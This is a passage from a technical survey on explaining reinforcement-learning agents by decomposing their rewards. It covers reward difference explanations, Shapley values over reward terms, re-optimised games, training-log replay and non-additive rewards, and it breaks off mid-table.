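Laroche and colleagues, who weren't working on explanation, reached the same rule and proved that it gives the global optimum if every term's learner observes the full state. The guarantee no longer applies if a learner observes only what matters to its own term, because it can't always tell which action is best for the total. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes another method, RD², that also picks the next action by the summed value.

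MacGlashan and colleagues extended value decomposition to agents with continuous actions, using an algorithm called soft actor-critic. The algorithm uses two networks to estimate each action's value and takes the lower estimate, to counter a tendency to overestimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward term gave worse results than taking every term's value from the network with the lower total. Learning the extra values slowed training on the walker's obstacle course from 174 to 142 steps per second.

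### The CliffWorld experiment

Juozapaitis and colleagues tested the three rules on CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the true term values exactly. Its reward has four terms: cliff, gold, monster and treasure. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for a gold bar. One treasure is worth 1 point and the other 15. The penalty for meeting the monster is 20 points in the paper's text but 2 in a caption. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. Under the best policy, the agent goes around and along the cliffs to the larger treasure.

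The experiment used a small neural network for each term and a discount factor of 0.99, with learning curves averaged over five runs. At intervals, the true term values of the agent's current policy were calculated and compared with the learned values. The agents trained with drQ and drSARSA found the optimal policy, and their errors fell almost to zero. HRA did not learn the optimal policy, and its errors remained large.

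In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent repeatedly moved right into a wall until the episode ran out, although moving up would have collected the treasure and ended the episode. It did this because its value for gold was higher for the moves that kept the episode going, since an agent pursuing only gold could still fetch some. Its value for treasure was hardly lower for those moves, since an agent pursuing only treasure could move up on the next step.

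A little imaginary gold is enough to cause this. Collecting 15 points one step later reduces their value to 14.85. If the agent expects gold worth more than 0.15 points, it therefore prefers the wall to the treasure and never collects either the gold or the treasure.

This experiment is strong evidence against basing explanations on HRA, but it doesn't show whether drQ or drSARSA is better. Both ended with almost no error, even though the agents still took random actions 10% of the time. The case for drQ over drSARSA rests on the convergence proof and on tasks where a random move can lose a lot of reward.

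### Reward difference explanations

Once an agent has a value for each term, explaining a preference takes one subtraction per term. The reward difference explanation (RDX) for preferring a₁ to a₂ in state s is the list of numbers

Δᵢ = wᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)].

Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced drQ for this purpose. They include the weights in the terms and plot the list as a bar chart. The numbers add up to the agent's preference, with positive numbers counting as reasons for a₁ and negative ones as reasons for a₂.

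*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game *Gopher*, with one reward term for the gopher and one for the ground. The example compares two actions, moving left and moving left while firing.

| Term | Left | Left and fire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.882 | 0.486 | 0.396 |
| Ground | 0.683 | 0.730 | −0.047 |
| Total | 1.565 | 1.216 | 0.349 |

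The agent prefers to move left without firing, entirely because of the gopher term. The ground term slightly favours firing, but its weight would have to be more than eight times larger to reverse this one preference, assuming the agent's later behaviour stayed the same.

The column can add up even when the term values are wrong. HRA's values add up to HRA's total because HRA calculates the total by adding them. A better check is to compare each value with what the designer knows about its term. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that HRA had learned large positive values in Lunar Lander for terms that can only subtract points. They traced the error to Adam, the program that adjusted the network's parameters. Adam could produce small positive values early in training, which later updates amplified. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in their agent, whose predicted crash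 penalty drifted above and below zero once the agent had learned to land. They corrected it by forcing the prediction to stay negative, which made the values easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent learned to land.

### Minimal sufficient explanations

A list of ten or more differences can overwhelm a reader. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore proposed the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which consists of a few positive differences that are enough to justify the choice and the negative differences that make all of those positive ones necessary.

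1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. This is the total disadvantage, d.
2. Take the positive differences from the largest down until their sum exceeds d. These terms form the positive set, MSX⁺.
3. Subtract the smallest difference in MSX⁺ from that sum. The result, u, is the advantage that remains without the weakest of the chosen reasons.
4. Take the negative differences from the largest in size down until their total exceeds u. These terms form the negative set, MSX⁻.

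Taking the largest terms first gives the smallest possible set, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum. Suppose a delivery robot compares two routes on six terms.

| Term | Difference |
|---|---|
| Progress | +7 |
| Punctuality | +4 |
| Comfort | +2 |
| Safety | −5 |
| Energy | −3 |
| Noise | −1 |

The robot prefers the first route by 4 points. The route's disadvantages total 9 points, more than progress alone can outweigh, but progress and punctuality together contribute 11. Without punctuality, only 7 points of advantage would remain, fewer than the 8 lost on safety and energy. The explanation is therefore that progress and punctuality together outweighed all the disadvantages, and that both were needed because of safety and energy. Comfort and noise are left out of the explanation.

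The four remaining differences add up to 3, not 4, so an MSX does not divide the preference the way an RDX does. It can also omit a term only slightly weaker than one it includes. If every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty because the first action is better on every term.

Both kinds of explanation are still in use. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey for radio engineers, presents drQ, RDX and MSX among its methods for explaining a reinforcement learning agent. Saulières describes an RDX that compares two robot speeds on four reward terms, from a study of people working alongside robots.

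### The Shapley value equals the reward difference

Juozapaitis and colleagues do not mention the Shapley value, but their reward differences are the Shapley values of the fixed-policy game. In that game, the number for a coalition C is the agent's preference when only the terms in C count. The agent still follows the policy π it learned from the full reward. We can apply value decomposition to the terms in C alone, which gives

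v(C) = Σ wᵢ[Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)] = Σ Δᵢ, where i runs over the terms in C.

The term values do not depend on C, because π is the same for every coalition. If term j joins a coalition that lacks it, the sum gains Δⱼ and nothing else changes:

v(C ∪ {j}) − v(C) = Δⱼ.

This holds for every C, so term j contributes Δⱼ in each of the n! orders. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, so φⱼ(v) = Δⱼ.

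In the *Gopher* example, the gopher term adds 0.396 to the preference and the ground term subtracts 0.047, whichever we add first. The preference goes from 0 to 0.396 and then to 0.349 if we start with the gopher term, or from 0 to −0.047 and then to 0.349 if we start with the ground term.

A game of this kind is called additive: each coalition's number is the sum of its members' separate numbers, so the terms don't interact. In the earlier example with progress, safety and energy, progress alone gave a preference of 6, safety alone gave 2, and the two together gave 12. In a fixed-policy game, the two together would have to give 8.

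Several disputes about the Shapley value also do not affect the result here. A term's stand-alone effect and its leave-one-out effect both equal Δᵢ, as do its Banzhaf value and its contribution in any single fixed order. A designer who objects to symmetry and counts only orders that start with the landing outcome will get the same shares as one who counts every order.

Adding the reward terms in any one order already gives the exact answer for the term values supplied, so averaging over orders adds computation but no information. Lunar Lander's nine terms form 512 coalitions and can be added in 362,880 orders, whereas a reward difference explanation (RDX) needs only nine subtractions. Sampling orders at random is unnecessary for the same reason.

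### What a fixed policy leaves out

A designer can use the fixed-policy game to measure what each term contributes to the values behind a choice. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the term values describe a single learned policy, so the game cannot show how the agent would behave after retraining without one of the terms.

This matters most for effective penalties, which can shape the whole policy during training and then almost never apply, because the agent has learned to avoid whatever triggers them. The reward difference for such a penalty will be close to zero in many states.

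In an invented example, a robot must choose between corridors A and B, and its reward has a progress term and a safety term. Corridor B is worth 11 points of progress. Corridor A contains a pit. Walking around the pit earns 10 points of progress and jumping it earns 13, but jumping also carries an expected safety penalty of 8 points, so in corridor A the trained robot would walk around the pit.

| Term | Corridor B | Corridor A, walking around | Difference |
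|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The robot prefers corridor B by 1 point, and the RDX attributes all of it to progress. Safety has a Shapley value of 0 in the fixed-policy game, because the robot would not jump in either corridor. But if the designer deleted the safety term and retrained the robot, it would jump the pit for 13 points and prefer corridor A by 2.

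## Letting the agent adapt when a term is removed

If the designer of the corridor robot deleted the safety term and retrained the robot, it would take a different route. Unlike a game with a fixed policy, the re-optimised game captures this change, because it gives each coalition of reward terms its own policy, the best one for those terms alone.

For a coalition C, let Q*_C(s, a) be the expected return from the terms in C if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy that is optimal for those terms. The game compares two actions, a and b:

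d(C) = Q*_C(s, a) − Q*_C(s, b).

With no terms, d is 0. With all of them, d is the preference of an optimally trained agent, so the total to divide is the same as in that agent's fixed-policy game. The two games differ in the values of coalitions that contain some but not all of the terms.

Let d be the robot's preference for corridor B over corridor A. With progress alone, the robot would jump the pit, so d is 11 − 13 = −2. With safety alone, d is 0, because the robot can avoid the pit in either corridor. With both terms, d is 1. Safety adds 0 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5. Progress adds −2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The reward difference explanation (RDX) attributed the whole difference of 1 to progress and none to safety, although only the safety term keeps the robot out of corridor A.

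The game is not additive because of the maximum in the equation for optimal action values:

Q*_C(s, a) = E[r_C + γ max Q*_C(s′, a′)], with the maximum taken over the next action a′.

The reward r_C is a sum over the terms in C, but the best next action can change from one coalition to another. A fixed policy acts the same way for every coalition. If a single policy happens to be best for all of them, fixing that policy gives the same game as letting the agent adapt.

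MacGlashan and colleagues use the same idea to define an ideal form of their influence metric, which compares the optimal policies with and without one term. However, the form they compute avoids re-optimising. Nobody appears to have calculated d for every coalition of a trained agent's reward terms, so the small examples below are constructed.

### One preference, four explanations

An agent with two reward terms and no discounting chooses between actions a and b. After action a, the agent chooses again, between an outcome that gives 10 points on term 1 and 0 on term 2, and one that gives 0 on term 1 and 8 on term 2. Action b ends the task immediately and gives 4 points on term 1 and 3 on term 2.

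| Terms present | Best return after a | Return after b | Preference for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Term 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The trained agent takes a and then collects the 10 points. Four measures of what each term contributed give four different answers.

| Measure | Term 1 | Term 2 | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDX | 6 | −3 | 3 | What does each term contribute, given what the agent will do next? |
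| Shapley value | 2 | 1 | 3 | How much does adding the term change the preference, averaged over both orders, if the agent adapts? |
| Leave-one-out effect | −2 | −3 | −5 | How much does the term add when the other is already present? |
| Stand-alone effect | 6 | 5 | 11 | How strongly would the agent prefer a if this were its only term? |

Term 2's contribution changes sign because what the agent does after a depends on which terms are present. With term 2 alone, the agent would go on to collect the 8 after a, so term 2 favours a by 5 points. When term 1 is also present, the agent goes for the 10 instead and gets nothing from term 2 after a. Term 2 then counts against a by the 3 points the agent would have received for b. Its Shapley value is the average of +5 and −3.

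According to the RDX, term 1 is the only reason for choosing a. Yet if the designer deleted term 1 and retrained the agent, the preference for a would rise from 3 points to 5. The agent would still choose a, but for the 8 points on term 2. Someone who used the RDX to predict the effect of deleting term 1 would wrongly expect the preference for a to fall.

The Shapley values of 2 and 1 also do not show how strongly the terms interact. Splitting the game into unanimity games gives components of 6 for term 1, 5 for term 2 and −8 for the pair, and each term's Shapley value is its own component plus half of −8. *CO-GRAFT* (2026), which divides the benefit of reinforcement learning among four roles within a search agent, reports these components alongside the Shapley values because a single number per role does not show how the roles interact. For one small language model, the interaction was negligible: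 training the reasoning role alone raised the score by 18.8 points, and the role's Shapley value was 20.6. In the two-term example, the interaction is larger in magnitude than either term's stand-alone effect, so a designer should see all three components.

The interaction is −8 because the agent can't get the best return on both terms after a. The best separate returns are 10 and 8, and the most it can get in total is 8 points short of their sum. After b there is no further choice, so there is no shortfall. For any two terms, the interaction is the shortfall after b minus the shortfall after a, so it can also be positive. This happens in the corridor example, where the shortfall of 3 points is in the corridor that the robot rejects.

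### Between full weight and none

Removing a term means reducing its weight to 0, and the agent's preference for an action can both rise and fall along the way. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that each policy's return is a linear function of the weights, and that the optimal return is convex and piecewise linear because it is the highest of these lines at each point. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same for the optimal value of each state. An action preference is the difference between two such functions, so it is also piecewise linear, but it need not be convex.

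In the two-term example, suppose the designer lowers the weight of term 1 and lets the agent re-optimise each time.

| Weight of term 1 | Best return after a | Return after b | Preference for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.0 | 8 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Until the weight reaches 0.8, the preference falls by 0.6 for each 0.1 cut in the weight, as the RDX of 6 implies. At 0.8, the two outcomes after a are equally good. Below 0.8, the agent switches to the 8 points on term 2, and each further cut makes a more attractive relative to b.

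The RDX is therefore correct for changes in a term's weight that are too small to change the best policy. The leave-one-out effect measures what happens when the weight falls all the way to 0, and the Shapley value averages that effect with the effect of removing the term when the other term is already absent.

### Dividing the best attainable return

A related game scores each set of terms C without comparing actions. Its value V(C) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from those terms, starting from a given state. In the state after action a, V is 10 for term 1 alone, 8 for term 2 alone and 10 for both.

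This game is subadditive, meaning that two separate groups of terms are never worth more together than the sum of what they are worth apart. To see why, take the best policy for groups C and D combined. Its return is the part it earns from C plus the part it earns from D. The first part can't exceed V(C), which is the most any policy earns from C, and the second can't exceed V(D). Therefore

V(C ∪ D) ≤ V(C) + V(D).

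In *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) list the corresponding result for action values. If a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones with non-negative weights, its optimal action value is at most the same weighted sum of the old optimal values. They wanted to reuse solved tasks when an agent meets a new one, so they also limited how far below the sum the true value can fall. For a weighted sum, the limit is the optimal value of an artificial task. The reward at each step of that task is the discounted gap, in the next state, between the value of choosing the best action separately for each term and the value of choosing one action for all of them. In the two-term example, the gap after a is 18 − 10 = 8, and the limit is exact.

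The same gap leaves agents trained with the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) stuck between goals, because HRA adds up the values each reward term would have if the agent pursued it alone. Laroche and colleagues describe the error as replacing a maximum of sums with a sum of maxima.

The argument for subadditivity also limits what the optimal policy earns from each group of terms. Let xᵢ be the return that the optimal policy for the full reward collects from term i. These returns add up to V for the full set. For any group C, the returns from the terms in C add up to at most V(C), because V(C) is the most that any policy could collect from C. Crediting each term i with xᵢ therefore never gives a group more than the agent could have earned from it.

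A similar condition defines the core in game theory. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, define the core of a game as the set of divisions that distribute the whole total and give every coalition at least its value in the game. When players share a cost instead of a gain, the inequality is reversed, so no group pays more than it would pay alone. The best attainable return resembles a shared cost in this respect, and the optimal policy's own term returns always satisfy the reversed condition.

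### Credit that no policy could earn

The Shapley value can violate this bound. Suppose an agent with three reward terms has only two policies. One earns 1 point on each of terms 1 and 2 and nothing on term 3. The other earns 1 point on term 3 and nothing on the other terms.

| Terms present | Best return |
|---|---|
| Any single term | 1 |
| Terms 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Terms 1 and 3 | 1 |
| Terms 2 and 3 | 1 |
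| All three | 2 |

Term 3 adds 1 point if it comes first and nothing otherwise, so its Shapley value is 1/3. Term 1 adds 1 point in every order except 3, 1, 2, where it joins term 3 alone and adds nothing because the agent can already earn 1 point. Its average over the six orders is 5/6, and term 2 receives the same by symmetry. Terms 1 and 3 together receive 5/6 + 1/3 = 7/6, although no policy earns more than 1 point from them.

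In this game, only one division of the 2 points respects the bound for every group. Terms 1 and 3 together can have at most 1 point, so term 2 must have at least 1. Terms 2 and 3 together can also have at most 1 point, so term 1 must have at least 1. That leaves nothing for term 3, so the division is (1, 1, 0), which equals the returns of the policy that the agent follows.

With only two terms, a term's Shapley value can't exceed its value alone. The Shapley value of term 1 is ½[V(1) + V(1, 2) − V(2)], which subadditivity keeps at or below V(1). With three or more terms, the bound still holds if each term's marginal contribution never grows as others join. This is the shared-cost counterpart of a result that Nagarajan and colleagues cite, that the core contains the Shapley value in a convex game, where marginal contributions never shrink. The three-term example doesn't meet the condition.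 Term 1 adds nothing to term 3 alone, but it adds 1 point when term 2 is also present, because terms 1 and 2 together make it worthwhile to switch policy.

This is a defect only if one reads the shares as earnings, which Shapley values don't record. Term 3 gets 1/3 because it would have governed the agent's behaviour if it had been added first. It earns nothing under the policy the agent follows, so a designer who read the 1/3 as a third of a point collected would be misled.

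The usual argument for choosing an allocation in the core is also weak here. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) notes that when an allocation is outside the core, some players have an incentive to form a different coalition and share the extra payoff among themselves. Reward terms can't leave, so this kind of stability is irrelevant to them.

Insisting on the bound also has a drawback. Suppose the second policy earns 1.9 points on term 3, and an adjustment to the reward raises this to 2.1. The agent switches policy, and the returns it collects jump from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 2.1). The Shapley values move only from about (0.53, 0.53, 0.93) to (0.50, 0.50, 1.10). For a designer tuning a reward, the jump accurately describes the change in behaviour, but it doesn't show how close the two policies were in total return.

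Housman and Clark (1998) proved a more general limitation. A rule is coalitionally monotonic if no member of a coalition loses when that coalition's number rises and every other coalition's number stays the same. The Shapley value has this property, but with four or more players, no rule that always picks a division in the core can have it. Young had already proved this for five or more players. The theorem is about games in general and leaves open whether some rule could satisfy both conditions for the narrower class of games that an agent's best returns produce.

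The bound also applies only to returns. For preferences, even the RDX can exceed what a term would give by itself. If we instead explain the preference for b over a in the two-term example, term 2 has an RDX of +3 but a stand-alone effect of −5. So a designer dividing an action preference among the terms can't use the bound to choose between the RDX and the Shapley value.

Nagarajan and colleagues make a different case against averaging, which fits term 2 in the earlier example quite closely. They study image features that raise a classifier's score when little else is visible but lower it in the complete image. In one experiment, they put a red marker on every dog picture and on 30% of cat pictures. The marker raised the cat score when most of the cat was hidden and lowered it when the cat was clearly visible. For most of 100 cat pictures, the Shapley value gave the marker more credit than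 the least core did. The least core is a division that comes as near as possible to the core when the core is empty. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire lowered the score from 9.00 to 7.80 when the stove was already clearly visible. The Shapley value still credited the fire with 3.60, while the least core credited it with 0.85.

Term 2 also helps alone and hurts when added to term 1, but the least core would not change its share. The two stand-alone effects, 6 and 5, add up to 8 points more than the total of 3. The least core takes half of that excess from each term, which gives (2, 1), the same as the Shapley value. Nagarajan and colleagues recommend the least core as a complement, and warn that a measure concentrating on large coalitions would miss the help a feature gives in small ones. Reporting term 2's two effects separately, +5 alone and −3 when added to term 1, is simpler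 and loses no information.

### Replaying a training log without its penalties

The game d assumes that the agent finds the optimal policy for every coalition, which a real agent may not do. A lander trained on the landing reward alone, with no shaping terms to guide it, might never land by chance and so never learn to, even though landing is optimal. Retraining for every coalition would measure what the agent learns in practice, but would take considerable computation.

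It takes less work to keep the original training data and change only the rewards in it. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) did this in *D'BEAST* with an agent that learned to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent stored its action values in a table and chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals every 0.2 seconds. Its reward added metres of progress and a bonus of 50 for reaching the goal, then subtracted small ongoing penalties and penalties for particular events. The penalty was 100 points for leaving the road and 1 point for minor hazards such as touching the edge of the lane.

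The researchers logged every update to the table. They labelled an update a bad experience if it involved one of the penalised events, and replayed the log from the same starting table in three ways. FULL repeats every update and reproduces the trained agent exactly. SKIP leaves out the bad experiences. NEUTRALIZE keeps them but removes their event penalties, so the agent still learns what happened next and what other reward it received. Each replay recalculates the best next action from its own table, so the policy can adapt to the altered rewards.

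Training had six stages, and each replay altered only the updates of one stage. In the last stage, the researchers altered only the final 1,200 episodes. They then tested each policy from 40 starting positions that the agent had not trained on.

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
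| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The full task was a 232-metre loop with four junctions, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The number of goals reached fell from 33 to none under both alterations, and all 40 failures under NEUTRALIZE were road departures. In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing the penalties did more damage than removing the experiences. Irfan and colleagues explain that under NEUTRALIZE the agent still receives the other rewards for a penalised action, and may come to prefer it.

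NEUTRALIZE comes closest in this literature to measuring a leave-one-out effect in a re-optimised game, with the event penalties as the term left out. The fall to zero is too large to dismiss, but its cause is less certain than it appears. The researchers trained each stage only once. Bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates replayed for the full task, and no control altered the same number of ordinary updates. Many choices were also near ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small disturbances could have changed them.

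The same study includes smaller tasks that show the effect on the preference between two actions. In a six-by-six grid with penalties for stepping into holes, the trained agent preferred moving up from the starting square over moving down by 5.61 points. Without the penalties, it preferred moving down by 1.06 points, and its route crossed a hole. The hole penalty's leave-one-out effect on that preference is therefore 6.67 points.

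Irfan and colleagues traced individual choices by the driving agent to individual events. In one state near a junction, the agent steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, driving straight on from that state had taken it off the road.

| What the replay includes | Preference for left and brake |
|---|---|
| Everything except this experience | −1.49 |
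| The experience without its penalty | 0.48 |
| The experience with its penalty | 6.14 |

The experience adds 1.97 points without its penalty, partly because the episode ended there, and the penalty adds another 5.66. Together they account for the whole change of 7.63, but they were measured only with the experience first, because a penalty can't enter the log without the experience it belongs to.

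Both steps also come last, after every other experience and penalty is in place. If the agent had learned the same thing from several road departures in the log, removing any one of them might have changed little. A Shapley value for the penalties as a reward term would also average over cases where the progress reward or the goal bonus was missing. A log that stored each reward term separately would allow this, since the same replay could run on any coalition of terms.

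Every coalition would still learn from data that the fully rewarded agent had collected. Irfan and colleagues point out that retraining would change which actions the agent explored and when its rule-based teacher stepped in, and that replay captures neither. Missing data can also cause errors, as in their CliffWalking task, where moving right from the start leads off the cliff. The trained agent valued that move at −109.17. SKIP removed the falls from the data, so the move's value stayed at its initial 0 and the agent kept walking off the cliff until time ran out.

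In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to methods that credit training records within a single round of learning, because an update can also change the data the agent collects later. Their highway simulation shows how much a penalty can shape those data. The agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right-hand lane, and it learned to speed up only after about 4 million steps. An agent retrained on a log of that training without the collision penalty would have to learn the value of driving fast from long stretches of slow driving.

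## Choice probabilities and rewards that are not plain sums

When the policy stays fixed, an action preference is a plain sum over the reward terms, so each term adds the same amount whichever terms are already present. Many quantities a designer might want to explain are not plain sums, such as the probability that the agent picks an action, or a reward that the training code cuts off at zero. For these, the amount a term adds again depends on the order in which terms are added, even though the agent's later behaviour never changes.

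### From preferences to choices

Some agents choose at random but favour better actions. A common rule is the softmax, which gives action a the probability

P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), where b runs over all actions.

A lower temperature τ makes the agent favour the best action more strongly. With two actions, the probability at a given τ depends only on the preference d: P(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)).

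In an invented example with a temperature of 1, progress favours action a over action b by 3 points and safety favours b by 1 point. The reward difference explanation (RDX) is therefore 3 for progress and −1 for safety. For each coalition, we recalculate only this choice and leave the agent's later choices unchanged.

| Terms present | Preference for a | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0% |
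| Progress | 3 | 95.3% |
| Safety | −1 | 26.9% |
| Both | 2 | 88.1% |

Safety lowers the probability by 23.1 percentage points if it is added first, but by only 7.2 if it is added after progress, because the softmax curve flattens as it nears 100%. Safety's Shapley value is the average of the two, −15.1 points. Progress raises the probability by 45.3 points if it is added first and by 61.2 if it is added after safety, so its Shapley value is 53.2 points.

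The reward terms interact only because the choice is measured as a probability. The logarithm of P(a)/P(b) equals d/τ, which is a plain sum over the terms, so on that scale the Shapley values are the RDX divided by the temperature. Percentage points are easier to read, but a designer who uses them has to average over the orders in which the terms are added.

The two shares add up to 38.1 points, not 88.1, because the agent would choose action a half the time with no reward. With Lunar Lander's four actions, this starting point would be 25%. Setting the empty coalition to 0 instead would divide the whole 88.1%. The first term added would then gain an extra 50 points, and since each term comes first in half the orderings, each share would rise by 25. Safety's share would become +9.9 points, even though safety is the only reason not to choose a. Shares of a probability are therefore hard to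 interpret unless the designer states the value of the empty coalition.

The convention matters even more for an agent that always takes the best action. A coalition's value can then be 1 if a is the best action under its terms and 0 otherwise. Progress alone gives 1, safety alone gives 0, and both together give 1. With no terms, the two actions tie, and there are at least three ways to score a tie.

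| Value of the empty coalition | Progress | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, because a is not strictly best | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ½, because the agent breaks ties at random | ¾ | −¼ | ½ |
| 1, because no action beats a | ½ | −½ | 0 |

Safety looks irrelevant under the first convention, and under the third it counts against action a as much as progress counts for a. Breaking ties at random is the easiest convention to defend because it matches how a softmax agent chooses as its temperature approaches zero.

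This game also ignores margins. If one term favours action a by 100 points and another favours it by 1 point, either term alone makes a the best action, so the two get equal shares. A designer who wants to know how strongly each term counted should explain the preference instead.

### Rewards clipped at zero

The reward itself may not be a plain sum. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation with nine weighted reward terms. The terms for following a commanded velocity have a maximum, but several penalties grow with the square of a speed or force, without limit. With the published weights, the penalty for a vertical speed of 0.5 metres per second equals the maximum reward for following the commanded horizontal velocity, so the total can easily fall below zero.

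LeggedGym-Ex is a training framework based on the code that Rudin and colleagues released. It adds up the weighted reward terms and then, if a setting is on, replaces any negative total with 0 (LeggedGym-Ex, *Developing Custom Reward Functions*). The setting is on by default (LeggedGym-Ex, *legged_robot_config.py*).

Suppose a robot earns 3 points for progress and loses 5 for excessive force on the same step. The sum is −2, which the program clips to 0.

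| Order | Progress adds | Force penalty adds |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, penalty | 3 | −3 |
| Penalty, progress | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −1.5 |

If the penalty comes first, the reward stays at 0, and adding progress does not raise it. The Shapley values are therefore +1.5 for progress and −1.5 for the penalty, compared with +3 and −5 before clipping. Increasing the penalty from 5 to 50 would not change them, because the penalty can only cancel the 3 points from progress.

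An action value is the expected discounted sum of these clipped rewards. Shapley values add across games, so we can divide each step's clipped reward among the terms, then discount each term's shares, sum them over time and average. The results add up to the action value of the reward the agent received.

The program's log does not have this property because it records each term before clipping. Its entries for the step above add up to −2, although the robot received 0. An RDX built from the log would explain a reward that the robot was not trained on.

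Another option is to treat the clipping as an extra term, worth +2 on this step. The reward is then a plain sum again, and an ordinary RDX divides it exactly. But the extra term has no weight for the designer to adjust, so if it accounts for much of a preference, the designer still has to work out which penalties caused the clipping.

### Rewards that multiply or depend on each other

Some designers multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies an energy score between 0 and 1 by a survival reward, which is 1 while the robot stays within set bounds and 0 otherwise. Because the reward is never negative, the robot gains by staying within bounds longer.

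A missing factor can be counted as 0 or as 1. Suppose the robot is within bounds, so its survival factor is 1, and its energy score is 0.6. If a missing factor counts as 0, only the full coalition has a non-zero reward, and each factor receives 0.3. If a missing factor counts as 1, the empty coalition has a reward of 1, survival receives 0, and energy receives −0.4, the difference between its score and a perfect 1. Counting a missing factor as 1 is closer to deleting it from the code.

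A reward can also depend on a condition. In one experiment on mathematics problems, *GDPO* gives a language model 1 point for a correct answer and another point if that answer is also short. The condition is meant to stop the model from collecting the easy reward for brevity while neglecting the harder one for correctness. A short, correct answer earns 2 points, and the Shapley values depend on what happens when the designer deletes the correctness reward. If the program still checks the answer before rewarding brevity, each term adds 1 point in either order, so each receives 1 point. If brevity can't earn anything without the correctness reward, correctness receives 1.5 points and brevity 0.5.

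### Mixing the values of two options

The closest worked-out precedent for these games is the index that Labreuche and Fossier devised for decisions with several criteria. Non-additive scores are common in that field. If a score is a plain sum, the values that two options share on some criteria can't affect how the options compare. Grabisch and Labreuche (2019), in *Interpretation of multicriteria decision making models with interacting criteria*, note that real preferences rarely meet this condition.

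Let U be the score, and let x and y be the two options to compare. For a coalition C of criteria, the game is

v(C) = U(y on the criteria in C, x on the rest) − U(x).

Each coalition therefore describes a mixed option. The empty coalition is x itself, so its value is 0 and no convention is needed.

Labreuche and Fossier prove that exactly one index satisfies six axioms. Null attribute and additivity correspond to Shapley's conditions, and equal treatment and efficiency are adapted to criteria that form a tree. Another axiom requires the index to depend only on the scores of mixed options, and the last requires it to stay consistent when a reader sees a simplified tree. If the score is a weighted sum, criterion i receives wᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ). With term values in place of criteria, this is the RDX, so the index extends the RDX to scores that aren't sums.

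Their examples use the Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that allows criteria to interact. Their version adds a weighted sum of the individual scores to weighted terms for the lower or the higher score in a pair of criteria. The lower score works like "and" because it is high only when both scores are high, while the higher score works like "or" because one high score is enough. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so an option that scores 0.7 on every criterion scores 0.7 overall. The Choquet integral is an ordinary weighted sum as long as the ranking of the criteria by score stays the same, but the weights in that sum change when the ranking does.

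In the maritime patrol example, a ship's priority depends on three scores between 0 and 1. D measures the mismatch between the ship's identification signal and the radar, S is suspicion of smuggling, and E is the ship's ability to escape interception. The priority is

[max(D, S) + min(D, E) + min(S, E)] / 3.

Suppose D and E both rise from 0 to 1. The effect depends on whether the patrol already suspects smuggling.

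| | No suspicion (S = 0) | Strong suspicion (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Priority before and after | 0 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Rise if only D changes | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rise if only E changes | 0 | 1/3 |
| Share of D | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Share of E | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The priority rises by 2/3 in both cases, but the main reason is a data mismatch for a ship that nobody suspects and the ability to escape for one already under suspicion.

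Labreuche and Fossier compare their index with an older measure that multiplies each option's scores by the weights that apply to that option, then subtracts one option's products from the other's. In their example, the overall score is half the first criterion's score plus half the lower of the two criteria's scores. The first criterion rises from 0.3 to 1 while the second stays at 0.9, so the overall score rises from 0.3 to 0.95. The older measure attributes 0.2 of this increase to the first criterion and 0.45 to the second, even though the second did not change. The new index attributes the whole increase of 0.65 to the first criterion.

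The same construction works for reward terms, but its results can differ from those we get by removing terms. Suppose two actions, a and b, each end the task after one step, and the program clips negative totals to zero. Both actions earn 3 points for staying upright, but a loses 5 points to a force penalty and b loses 1. After clipping, a earns 0 and b earns 2.

| Game | Upright | Force penalty |
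|---|---|---|
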